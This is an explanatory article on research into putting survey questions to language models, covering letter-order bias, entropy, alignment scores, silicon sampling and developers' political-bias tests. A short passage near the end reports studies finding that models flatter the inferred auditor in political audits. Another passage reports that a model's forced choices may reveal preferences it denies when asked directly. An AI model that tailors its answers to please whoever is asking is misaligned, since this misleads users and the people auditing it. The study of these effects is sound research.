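# Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo's critique of language models as survey respondents and opinion holders

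## Why researchers put survey questions to language models

A large language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word is after a given text. Since 2022, researchers have been giving these models multiple-choice questions from opinion polls, for two reasons. Some want to simulate respondents. If a model can answer as a retired churchgoer from Ohio would, it might replace part of an expensive human survey, or at least help to plan one. Others want to know whose views a chatbot's answers reflect when people ask it about guns or abortion, so they compare the model's answers with polling data.

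Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, argue that the usual way of surveying the models serves neither purpose well. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo was a doctoral researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen when the paper appeared. Moritz Hardt is a director there, and Celestine Mendler-Dünner leads its Algorithms and Society group. They argue that the models' tendencies to choose the option labelled "A" and to spread answers evenly explain much of what earlier researchers had read as opinion. But those researchers had a serious case, and the critique is hard to understand without it.

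### How to survey a model

The disputed method comes from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* The researcher writes out the question, lists the options on separate lines labeled A, B, C and so on, and ends with the word "Answer:". The model then assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The researcher keeps only the probabilities of the option letters and rescales them to sum to 1.

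Suppose a question has two options, and the model gives 0.45 to "A", 0.15 to "B" and the other 0.40 to tokens that are not answers. The researcher divides the first two probabilities by their sum, 0.60, and takes the results, 0.75 for "A" and 0.25 for "B", as the model's survey response. In an exam-style test, only the most likely answer would count. Here the researcher compares the 0.75 with the share of people who chose "A", so one model's probabilities stand in for a whole population's answers. Santurkar and colleagues found that the answer letters received at least 30 per cent of the probability on average. They considered this reasonable, but for some models the rescaled figures may rest on less than half of the original probability.

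*QSTN* (2025), a software framework for giving questionnaires to models, also offers other ways to collect answers. It can force a model to output one of the options, let it write freely and classify the text afterwards, or ask it to state a percentage for each option. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) reports that reading the first token remains popular, but warns that this token does not always agree with what the model goes on to write.

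The type of model answering the questions matters a good deal. A base model has learned only to predict text, most of it from the internet. Developers make instruction-tuned models, such as chat assistants, by training base models further to follow instructions or to produce answers that people prefer.

One more tool recurs throughout the dispute. Normalised entropy measures how evenly a set of answers is spread. For k options with shares p₁ to pₖ, it is

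H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k.

With two options, a 50–50 split has an entropy of 1, a 90–10 split has 0.47, and a unanimous answer has 0. The entropy is the same whichever option is ahead, so 90 per cent "yes" and 90 per cent "no" get the same value. For human answers, it varies widely from question to question. When the US Census Bureau asks people their sex, the answers split almost evenly and the entropy is close to 1. When it asks whether they have given birth in the past year, most say no, and the entropy is far lower.

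### Simulating respondents

Argyle, Busby and colleagues write in *Out of One, Many* (preprint 2022, published in *Political Analysis* in 2023) that language models "do not contain just one bias, but many", and that a researcher can choose among them. People who worry about bias in language models usually treat it as a single property of the whole model.

A language model gives each possible next word a probability that depends on the text so far. After "Can you come", the word "home" is more likely than "bananas", but after "Can you eat", "bananas" is more likely. Researchers reason that a first-person paragraph about the speaker's race, age, party and church attendance should likewise shift the probabilities towards what people with that background tend to write. The model may have learned how people's attitudes relate to their backgrounds if its training text contains those links. Argyle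 and colleagues call the extent to which it has learned them its algorithmic fidelity. They call the first-person paragraph a backstory, and a set of simulated respondents, one for each backstory, a silicon sample.

They set four criteria for fidelity:

- Readers cannot tell the model's responses from human ones (the "Social Science Turing Test").
- Readers can infer from a response the main elements of the backstory behind it ("backward continuity").
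- The response follows naturally from the backstory in form, tone and content ("forward continuity").
- The links among ideas, demographics and behaviour match those in comparable human data ("pattern correspondence").

They give no numerical threshold for any of these. They ask for repeated support across data sources, measures and groups, which leaves a fair amount to judgement.

Their first study mainly addresses the items on the list that involve readers. GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2020, produced four-word descriptions of Democrats and Republicans from the backstories of real survey participants. The researchers then hired 2,873 people to judge both human and generated descriptions. The judges thought a human had written 61.7 per cent of the human descriptions and 61.2 per cent of GPT-3's. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 59.5 per cent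 of the human descriptions and 52.2 per cent of GPT-3's, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance.

An obvious objection is that the people who write on the internet are not a fair sample of any electorate. Silicon sampling has an answer to this. Let V be a vote and B a backstory. The population's voting pattern is then

P(V) = Σ P(V|B) P(B), summed over all backstories.

Without correction, a model supplies both P(V|B), the chance of a vote given a backstory, and P(B), the mix of backstories, which is skewed. The researcher therefore draws the backstories from a nationally representative survey and takes only P(V|B) from the model. For example, if a model gives younger people a 40 per cent chance of voting Republican and older people 60 per cent, and 70 per cent of its training text comes from younger people, its uncorrected estimate is 46 per cent. If the real electorate is half young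 and half old, the corrected estimate is 50 per cent. This method corrects only the mix of people, so it will not help if the model is wrong about how older people vote.

Study 2 tested P(V|B) on the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US voters. For each participant in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 waves, the researchers wrote a backstory from up to ten facts, including race, age, ideology and party. They then recorded the probability GPT-3 assigned to each candidate's name after the words "In [year], I voted for". For 2016, it gave Trump an average probability of 0.432, compared with 0.477 among the real respondents. The match was closer for 2012 (0.391 for Romney against 0.404) and worse for 2020 (0.472 for Trump against 0.412), which came after GPT-3's training text ended. The 2016 and 2020 errors, of four to six points, would be serious in forecasting a close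 election, but Argyle and colleagues care more about whether GPT-3 matches how different kinds of people vote.

To measure that, they counted any probability above 0.5 as a Republican vote and computed a tetrachoric correlation. This statistic assumes that a continuous leaning lies behind each two-way choice, and it estimates how closely two sets of leanings are related. A value of 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between GPT-3's votes and the real ones was 0.92 in 2016. This is a more demanding measure than the share of votes matched. Among liberals that year, GPT-3 matched 95 per cent of votes, which is easy when nearly everyone in a group votes the same way, but the correlation was 0.73.

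| Group | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Strong partisans | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weak partisans | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Pure independents | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.02 |

*Tetrachoric correlation between GPT-3's votes and those of real respondents.*

The last row shows that GPT-3's guesses about independents in 2020 were barely better than chance, with 53 per cent agreement. The backstory includes the person's party, so predicting how strong partisans vote requires little more than knowing which candidate belongs to which party. For independents, the model has to rely on the rest of the backstory. Argyle and colleagues reply that political scientists also find this group the hardest to predict. That is fair, but it also means that the high overall correlation depends heavily on the easy cases.

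In Study 3, which went beyond voting, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 eleven of a person's real answers from the 2016 survey, laid out as an interview, and had it produce the twelfth. They then used Cramér's V to compare how strongly pairs of questions were linked in the human and the generated data. This statistic runs from 0, where knowing someone's answer to one question doesn't help in guessing the other, to 1, where it determines the other. They report a mean difference of 0.026 between the two sets of values, which is small on that scale. A mean can hide larger errors on particular pairs of questions, but the generated data also mostly matched the human data in which links were weak and which were strong.

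Study 2 compared the probabilities of candidates' names, and Study 3 sampled written answers. Neither used the letter method, so a preference for the letter "A" cannot account for the results.

Surveying a language model is cheap. Argyle and colleagues' Study 1 cost $29 in GPT-3 fees, and they suggest using silicon samples to try out question wordings and find promising hypotheses before paying for human respondents. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that the practice has since spread to market research, psychology and behavioural economics. But *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) points to a growing literature in which simulated samples fail to match the human distributions they are meant to reproduce.

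### Finding out whose opinions a model reflects

Santurkar and colleagues were concerned instead that chatbots may influence people who ask them about contested matters with no correct answer. Internet writers, the crowdworkers who rate a model's answers and the developers all shape its replies, so it is hard to predict whose views will dominate. Opinion polls are a convenient way to measure whose views a model reflects, because experts have chosen the topics and worded the questions carefully, and thousands of people from known groups have already answered.

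The team put 1,498 questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The questions covered subjects from gun ownership to trust in science. The team then compared each model's responses with those of the US public as a whole and of 60 demographic groups.

The comparison rests on an alignment score. For each question, the Wasserstein distance is the least work it takes to turn one distribution of answers into the other, where work means the share of answers moved times the number of steps it moves along the scale. With N options the distance can be at most N − 1. The score is therefore

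1 − (Wasserstein distance) / (N − 1), averaged over all questions,

and 1 is a perfect match. Take a question with four options, running from "a great deal" to "not at all". Suppose that 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of people choose them, in that order, and that a model gives each option 25 per cent. Matching the people means moving 15 points three steps, from the last option to the first, and 5 points one step, from the third to the second. The distance is 0.15 × 3 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.5, and the score is 1 − 0.5/3 = 0.83.

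The measure improves on simpler ones because it penalises a model less for being slightly off than for being at the wrong end of the scale. But 0.83 is a respectable score by the study's standards, and the imaginary model got it with answers that don't depend on the question.

None of the nine models represented the country well. All 60 groups were closer to overall public opinion than any model was, and most models were about as far from it as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. The base models came closest to people with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. OpenAI's feedback-tuned models shifted towards liberal, educated and well-off people, but AI21's tuned model did not. All the models poorly matched some groups, including people over 65 and the widowed.

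| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Aged 18–29 | 0.795 | 0.700 |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.770 | 0.698 |
| Widowed | 0.777 | 0.694 |

*Alignment scores of two OpenAI models with selected groups.*

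The groups' scores differ by a few hundredths at most. The tuned model scores lower with liberals than the base model does, but its scores with moderates and conservatives fell further. Santurkar and colleagues trace this to very low entropy. On most questions text-davinci-003 put more than 99 per cent of its probability on one option, so it matched the most common liberal answer but did not reproduce the disagreement among liberals. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 per cent.

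Their explanation for the poor match with older people is less convincing. They note that almost none of the crowdworkers who helped OpenAI tune its models were over 65. Yet the gap between young and old is 0.025 for the base model, which had no such tuning, and only 0.002 for text-davinci-003.

Researchers can put survey questions to language models without assuming that the models believe anything. They speak of models' opinions as shorthand, but "do not view LMs as having their own opinions", only as reflecting the opinions of the people who helped make them.

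The researchers also tried steering the models by telling them to answer as a member of one of 22 groups or by giving them details about the group. On 500 contentious questions, most models' answers moved somewhat closer to the group's, but the models still matched some groups better than others.

That experiment tests whether a model can imitate group G when told to. The headline findings concern a separate claim, that a model resembles group G by default. A model could imitate many groups well on instruction yet resemble none by default, or its default answers could match those of rural Catholics exactly and stay the same when it is given a backstory. Silicon sampling needs only the imitation, since the researcher supplies the backstories. The main experiments of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues give the models no backstory, so they are direct evidence only about default resemblance. They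 count against silicon sampling only to the extent that the same faults persist when a model is given a person to imitate.

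## What Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner found

Santurkar and colleagues asked models opinion questions, and it is hard to say what a model's answers to those should look like. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues began with 25 plainer questions from the 2019 American Community Survey, in which the US Census Bureau asks people about things like their age, schooling, health insurance, disabilities, military service and income. As a reference, they used the anonymised answers of about 3.2 million people.

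A census is a useful test because the Bureau already knows how people answer. If a model's answers reflect any human population, their entropy should be high on the question about sex and low on the one about giving birth in the past year. A researcher can check this without deciding which population the model should resemble, since far fewer than half the people in any country gave birth in the past year.

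The 43 models ranged from the smallest GPT-2, with 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to GPT-3, with 175 billion. They included base and instruction-tuned models, and also GPT-4, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed. The researchers used Santurkar and colleagues' letter method, asked each question separately and gave the models no backstory. They made small changes to the questionnaire, such as replacing written-in ages and incomes with ranges.

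The results barely changed when the researchers varied the prompt. The original prompt used the census form's wording, "this person's sex", without saying who the person was or where they lived. They tried naming the survey, telling the model to answer as if it lived in a US household, and asking "What is your sex?" instead. They also tried the prompts of earlier studies, including Argyle and colleagues' interview format. They did not repeat these checks on OpenAI's models because of the cost.

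### The pull of the letter "A"

In the first experiment, the answer options appeared in the same order as on the census form. The entropy of a base model's answers depended on the model and hardly at all on the question. For example, a given model spread its answers about as widely on the question about recent births as on the one about sex. Entropy rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in model size.

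This made the researchers suspect that the layout of the questions mattered more than their content. They repeated each question with the answers in different orders, always keeping the letters alphabetical, and measured what they call A-bias. For a question with k options, it is

A-bias = P("A") − 1/k,

where P("A") is the probability of "A" averaged over the orderings. It is 0 if the letter has no pull. A model that always picks "A" on a two-option question has an A-bias of 0.5, and one that never does has −0.5.

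Suppose a model chooses "A" 88 per cent of the time when "A" means "yes" and 84 per cent of the time when "A" means "no". The average is 86 per cent, so the A-bias is 0.36. A researcher who used only the first order would report that the model answers "yes" 88 per cent of the time, while a researcher who used only the second would report 16 per cent.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found substantial A-bias in every model. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, which tended to put nearly all their probability on one answer. This explains the link between model size and entropy, because a model that nearly always picks "A" has low entropy on every question. Instruction-tuned models had about as much A-bias as base models. Because the census form lists "male" first, GPT-2 seems to represent a population with far too many men, and listing "female" first would make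 it seem to represent one with far too many women.

People also tend to favour options near the top of a list, so the models might have picked up a human habit. In the main experiment "A" always came first, so a preference for the letter couldn't be distinguished from a preference for the position. The researchers therefore shuffled letters and positions separately, using open models of up to 30 billion parameters. They found both biases on most questions, but the preference for "A" was generally stronger than the preference for the first option, especially in the smaller models. People's preference for early options can't explain why a model picks "A" when it comes second.

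They suspected that the small models preferred "A" because it is a common first word in English sentences. When they replaced the label "B" with "I", which is even more common, the small models preferred "I" to "A". Using letters that are not common first words, such as "R", "S" and "N", reduced the letter bias somewhat, but the models then relied more on position, so choosing better letters helps little.

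The researchers also suggest that small models cannot answer lettered multiple-choice questions. They cite *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), by Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Hardt, for the claim that only sufficiently large models have this ability. The two explanations fit together, because a model that has not learned that "A" stands for the text printed beside it has little to go on except how often each letter usually comes next. If so, the small models' answers reflect a failure to handle the format and are weak evidence of what the models have learned about Americans.

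### What is left after averaging

To remove these biases, the researchers calculated an adjusted response by averaging each model's responses over all possible orders of the options. They used at most 5,000 orders for long questions and at most 50 for OpenAI's models, which cost money to query. Survey designers shuffle options for human respondents for the same reason. In the example above, "yes" gets 88 per cent in one order and 16 per cent in the other, so the adjusted response is 52 per cent "yes".

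After this adjustment, the base models' entropy was close to 1 on every question. They gave nearly equal shares to "yes" and "no" on the question about recent births, just as they did to "male" and "female" on the question about sex. Entropy no longer rose with model size, so the earlier rise had come from the ordering and labelling biases.

A uniform adjusted response shows only that, on average, the content of the options made no difference to the model's answers. These results are therefore not evidence of balanced views. A model that gives "A" a probability of 90 per cent whichever of two options it labels has an adjusted response of exactly 50–50, even though it never produces an even answer.

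Averaging over the two answer orders can also shrink a real signal. Suppose that the wording alone would make a model favour "yes" by odds of 9 to 1, or 90 per cent, and that the label "A" multiplies an option's odds by 9. "Yes" then gets about 99 per cent when it comes first, but only 50 per cent when "no" comes first, because the two effects cancel. The adjusted response is about 74 per cent, and a much stronger bias towards "A" would bring it close to 50. A near-uniform result is therefore better evidence of missing knowledge in a model with weak A-bias than in a small model that almost always picks "A".

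By contrast, the instruction-tuned models' adjusted responses varied considerably from question to question, so the questions' content did affect them. But their answers were generally still more evenly spread than the census answers, and tuning did not reliably bring them closer to the census. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues saw a trend in that direction only among the largest models, which they put at more than 70 billion parameters.

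They measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, because most census options have no natural order and the Wasserstein distance needs one. If a model gives option i the share rᵢ and the population gives it cᵢ, the divergence is

KL = Σ rᵢ log(rᵢ / cᵢ), summed over the options.

This measure is 0 for a perfect match and grows quickly when a model puts weight on an option that few people choose. GPT-4 came closest to the human answers, but it was nearer to the census than to uniform answers on only 6 of the 25 questions. In a 2023 version of the paper, which did not cover GPT-4, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the best model, text-davinci-003, was nearer to the census on 3. They also noted that a uniform answer will match the census by coincidence on an evenly split question such as sex.

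This count is a harsh test, though. If 90 per cent of people say "no" and a model gives "no" 70 per cent, the model correctly favours the more common answer. But its divergence from the census is 0.15 (using natural logarithms) and its divergence from a 50–50 split is 0.08, so the question counts as nearer to uniform. GPT-4's 6 out of 25 shows that its answers were a poor substitute for census data, but they may still have contained information about the population on the other 19 questions.

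### Why some groups seem better represented

The census results matter for opinion research because a near-uniform model's alignment score with a group depends mainly on how evenly the group's answers are split. With two options, the score is 1 minus the difference between the model's share for an option and the group's. A model that answers 50–50 therefore scores 0.95 with a group that splits 55–45. It scores 0.60 both with a group that splits 90–10 and with one that splits 10–90, although those two groups hold nearly opposite views.

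Averaged over many questions, such a model will appear most aligned with whichever group's answers are spread most evenly across the options. The ranking therefore reflects differences between the groups and gives almost no information about the model. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared the models with the populations of the 50 US states, they found that the more evenly a state's residents answered, the more closely every model matched them. The states ranked in much the same order for models with different training data and tuning.

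The researchers then repeated the work on opinion surveys. They used the Pew questions from Santurkar and colleagues and about 2,300 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes Surveys and the World Values Survey, which cover some 60 countries. Esin Durmus and colleagues had used the second set in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). By the earlier studies' own alignment measures, every model tested was closer to uniform answers than to any demographic group or country. Groups whose answers were spread more evenly across the options again got higher alignment scores, particularly after adjustment.

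This explains several of Santurkar and colleagues' findings more simply. They had suggested that the base models matched the same groups best because the models were trained on text from similar pools of internet writers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues checked how evenly each group's answers to the Pew questions were spread across the options. The base models' closest matches (people with low incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics) had the most evenly spread answers in their categories. People over 65 and the widowed, whom all the models matched poorly, had the least evenly spread answers in theirs. The poor match with older people can therefore be explained without assuming that they were missing from the training data or from the crowdworkers who rated answers.

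In Santurkar and colleagues' results, the smallest model, OpenAI's ada (350 million parameters), scored higher than the other eight with every ideological group and every income group. Its scores ran from 0.791 to 0.822 across the ideological groups and from 0.807 to 0.833 across the income groups. Ada was also the only model whose answers did not generally move closer to a group's when they told it to imitate that group. Its high scores are more likely to come from evenly spread answers than from having absorbed American opinion best, although the small models in the census experiment tended to choose "A" instead.

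Santurkar and colleagues described a random baseline, but it picks a single option for each question. On a two-option question, it averages 0.5 with any group, while a 50–50 response scores between 0.5 and 1. A model could therefore comfortably beat the random baseline without reflecting anyone's opinions, so uniform answers are the more useful baseline.

### Where the explanation falls short

Entropy is only a proxy for what the alignment score measures. On a question with four ordered options, a group that splits 50/50/0/0 and one that splits 0/50/50/0 both have a normalised entropy of 0.5. But the first group is a Wasserstein distance of 1.0 from uniform and the second only 0.5, because the second group's answers are in the middle of the scale. A uniform model would score 0.67 with the first and 0.83 with the second. In the 2023 version, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues avoided this problem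 by comparing a model's alignment with each group to that group's own alignment with uniform answers. The later switch to entropy made the claim easier to state but a little less exact.

The explanation also does not easily account for the liberal shift that Santurkar and colleagues saw in OpenAI's tuned models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that this shift "could be an artifact of systematic biases", but they left OpenAI's models out of the Pew replication because of the cost. Santurkar and colleagues had run their own check, with each question's options in random order.

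| Group | ada | ada, shuffled | text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-003, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.809 | 0.661 | 0.639 |
| Conservative | 0.810 | 0.805 | 0.683 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.811 | 0.705 | 0.687 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.787 | 0.721 | 0.708 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.779 | 0.711 | 0.703 |

*Alignment scores from Santurkar and colleagues, with the options in Pew's order and in a random order.*

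Ada fits the critique, since it scores highest with moderates in both orders. Text-davinci-003 does not, because it scores highest with liberals even though moderates answer more evenly. Shuffling also widens its gap between liberals and conservatives from 0.038 to 0.047. Santurkar and colleagues used one random order per question, which is a weaker correction than averaging over all orders. Still, there is no obvious reason why a preference for "A" would favour liberal answers once the order is random. The model's unadjusted responses also had very low entropy, so they were far from uniform. The critique explains the base models' rankings well, but it has not explained text-davinci-003's.

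The critique's claims became broader between versions of the paper. In 2023, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues mainly concluded that models' answers do not resemble those of a human population, and much of their evidence came from a classifier that could tell generated questionnaires from real ones. In the 2024 conference version, the classifier is in an appendix and the abstract includes the explanation of alignment scores. There they conclude that, for all the models and surveys they considered, alignment appears to be "a proxy for the entropy of subgroups".

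They also report three exceptions, all instruction-tuned models from Meta: Llama 2 70B Chat and the two Llama 3 Instruct models. On the Pew questions in their original order, these models' scores did not follow the groups' entropy. After adjustment they did, and the researchers take this as a sign that ordering and labelling biases had caused the difference. That is plausible but not certain, because averaging can also weaken a real signal. All three were built on the most heavily pre-trained models in the comparison, but the base versions had the same pre-training and were not exceptions, so computing power alone cannot explain the difference. It is still risky to assume that newer instruction-tuned models will follow the pattern.

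## Can survey answers measure a model's values or political leaning?

When a researcher surveys a chatbot and concludes that it leans left, the conclusion rests on three assumptions about the letter probabilities:

- They stay about the same when the researcher changes something that should not matter, such as the order of the options.
- They depend on what the options say.
- They predict what the model writes when people use it in the ordinary way.

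If all three hold, the answers are good evidence of the model's politics, meaning only a political lean in what it writes. A questionnaire can't settle whether a model has values in the way a person does. The census experiment showed that base models' answers changed with the order of the options and barely depended on their content. Tuned models, which are the ones people talk to, are a harder case.

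### The liberal shift after reshuffling

When Santurkar and colleagues shuffled the answer options, the rankings of models and groups stayed largely the same, and text-davinci-003 and at least one other tuned model remained closer to liberals than to conservatives. This counts against the suggestion by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues that response biases produced the liberal shift in OpenAI's tuned models.

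| Model | Pew's order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| davinci (base) | 0.001 | −0.009 |
| text-davinci-001 | 0.008 | 0.030 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.019 | 0.041 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.038 | 0.047 |

*Alignment score with liberals minus score with conservatives, calculated from the scores of Santurkar and colleagues.*

Shuffling the options widened the gap in all three tuned models, though it should have shrunk the gap if option order had produced the shift. Evenly spread answers can't explain the gap either. After shuffling, all four base models score slightly higher with conservatives than with liberals, which suggests that conservatives' answers are a bit more evenly spread. A near-uniform model would therefore look conservative. Text-davinci-003 also put nearly all its probability on one option for most questions.

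However, a model that answers with near-certainty can score higher with one group than another even when most people in both groups agree with it. If 80 per cent of liberals and 60 per cent of conservatives say "yes" to a question, a model that is certain to say "yes" scores 0.80 with liberals and 0.60 with conservatives. In one comparison, on contentious topics, Santurkar and colleagues sharpened each group's answers towards its most common one, which largely removes this problem. Text-davinci-003's answers came close to the sharpened answers of liberals and moderates. This is better evidence than the raw scores that the content of the options affected the model's answers, but it suggests that the model was less distinctly liberal.

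A single label also leaves out much of the variation between topics. For each model, Santurkar and colleagues counted how often the group it matched best overall was also its best match on a particular topic. For text-davinci-003, this was true 57.5 per cent of the time. On religion, the model was closer to conservatives.

Changing the prompt had a larger effect, at least on the ranking of the models. On 500 contentious questions, the researchers added an instruction to select one option, with or without a worked example. With the usual prompt, ada had the highest overall score, 0.826, and davinci had 0.793. With the instruction and example, ada scored 0.832 and davinci 0.852, and three other models also scored higher than ada. Davinci's rise of 0.06 is large, since the ideological groups' scores differ by only a few hundredths within each of these two models.

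### Format effects in newer models

Survey designers have long corrected for people's response biases, but their corrections may not work for models. As Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues found in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (2023) that models' biases on survey questions are generally unlike people's.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other leading models of the time on 180 questions from global opinion surveys. In some runs they reversed the answer scale, and in others they asked for an option's text instead of its number. These format changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was the standard deviation between the average answers of 15 countries. A study could therefore find a model closer to Japan than to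 Germany because of how the questions were formatted. The models gave written answers, so the instability is not limited to the probabilities of answer letters.

Khan and colleagues also looked for cultural preferences without asking about values. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and the five models rated 600 pairs. Asking a model to explain its reasoning before rating had a strong effect on preferences between long-term and short-term outlooks (an effect size of 0.770), but almost none on preferences about hierarchy (0.015). The stability of the ratings thus depended on the subject, and Khan and colleagues stop short of calling such evaluations fundamentally invalid.

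### Coherent preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) concluded much more confidently that large models have value systems, which become more coherent as the models grow. They wrote 500 short outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The models could reply only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, as the critique recommends.

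They then fitted a utility model, which gives each outcome x an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The predicted chance that a model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the average value of x is 1 higher than that of y, and both variances are 0.5, the chance is 84 per cent. A good fit means that a single ranking of the outcomes accounts for most of the choices.

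The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, the chance of a cycle (preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x) fell below 1 per cent. Random choices would produce cycles a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns among three outcomes are cycles. A preference for the letter "A" can't produce this result, because combining answers from both orders of the options cancels that preference out.

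Coherence is weaker evidence of values than it may seem, because a model that had only learned which outcomes people usually describe as good would also rank them consistently. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' rankings became more alike, which they suspect is due to overlapping training data. To answer the objection that coherence doesn't show values, they argue that models act on their rankings. When they asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This does test whether forced choices predict written answers, but choosing a painting to save is very different from taking a position on abortion policy.

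Their political results need more caution. They elicited models' preferences among 150 US policy proposals and found that most models clustered together, in line with earlier reports of a left-leaning bias. But they mapped the models by comparing them with politicians whose preferences they had simulated with Llama 3.3 70B, so the map's accuracy depends on the accuracy of that simulation.

The main dispute is over the use of forced choices. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues compared the same countries on a four-point scale with no middle option and also found unequal preferences. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose "No preference" in every comparison. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that the model may deny such preferences if asked outright, and they think forced choices reveal them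 anyway. Khan and colleagues' experiment can't rule that out, because a model trained to call all lives equal would choose the neutral option whenever it had one. The forced choices would matter if someone used GPT-4o to rank patients or refugees, while the neutral answers are a better guide to what it tells a person who asks about its preferences.

### From questionnaires to ordinary use

Santurkar and colleagues left open whether multiple-choice answers carry over to conversation. Their data gave some reason to doubt that they do, because text-davinci-003's refusal rate on the survey was only about 2 per cent, even though developers encourage tuned models to avoid taking sides on contentious issues.

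Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that Wang, Ma and colleagues, in *"My Answer Is C"* (2024), found that tuned models' first-token probabilities do not consistently match the answers the models write. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger and colleagues argued that real users rarely ask chatbots survey questions. They tested models on the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz that places people on a left–right and an authoritarian–libertarian axis. When models could answer freely, their answers could differ strongly from those they gave when forced to choose an option, according to *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025). Newer models have replaced those tested in both studies, so the size of the mismatches is now of historical interest.

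The choice of test still matters for recent models, and even switching between two questionnaires that both ask for a position can change the result. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compares models' answers to 67 policy questions from a Swiss voting-advice site with their answers to real referendum questions. The models leaned progressive on the policy questions and were closer to the centre on the referendum questions.

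In a much larger Swedish study, described in Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), researchers had Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Mistral, GPT and Grok write about 107 political issues before that year's election. The 77 kinds of task included analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts. The researchers classified about 148,000 texts as positive, negative or neutral on each issue and compared them with the parties' positions. Most models usually ended up near the middle of Swedish politics and favoured no party. GPT's texts were mostly neutral, while Grok differed clearly from the others on migration, crime and gender.

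A model's survey answers may depend on who is asking as well as on the format. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) draws on 30,990 responses from six models to the Political Compass Test and Pew questions. It attributes part of what such audits measure to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the person it is talking to. Shuffling the answer options does not correct for this. A model's answers could be stable, depend entirely on the content of the options, and still reflect the sort of person who usually asks such questions.

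Researchers still use questionnaires, partly because the results are easy to compare. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026) describes how Danish researchers put statements from candidate tests to several leading chatbots in early 2026. *AuAu* (2026), a test for authoritarian attitudes, combines 15 sets of survey questions. These surveys mix statements worded in opposite directions, which *AuAu* relies on to limit the effect of response biases. A model that agreed with everything would then get a middling score, which would be no more informative than a 50–50 adjusted response. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) uses both a five-point scale and open answers, which is safer.

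### How developers measure political bias

Model developers have largely stopped using multiple-choice tests for this purpose. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI argues that such tests cover only a small part of everyday use. It wrote roughly 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five prompts per topic ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking then graded each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1, checking for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

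The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. Neutral prompts produced little bias, while charged prompts produced more, especially liberal ones. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show political bias, but those responses include recipes and computer code, so the estimate is a poor measure of bias in political conversations.

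Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that ask for the same kind of help from opposing sides, such as an essay for and an essay against a policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model refused. The scores for even-handedness were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. The comparison was not quite equal, because Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their developers' standing instructions but GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can noticeably affect the scores.

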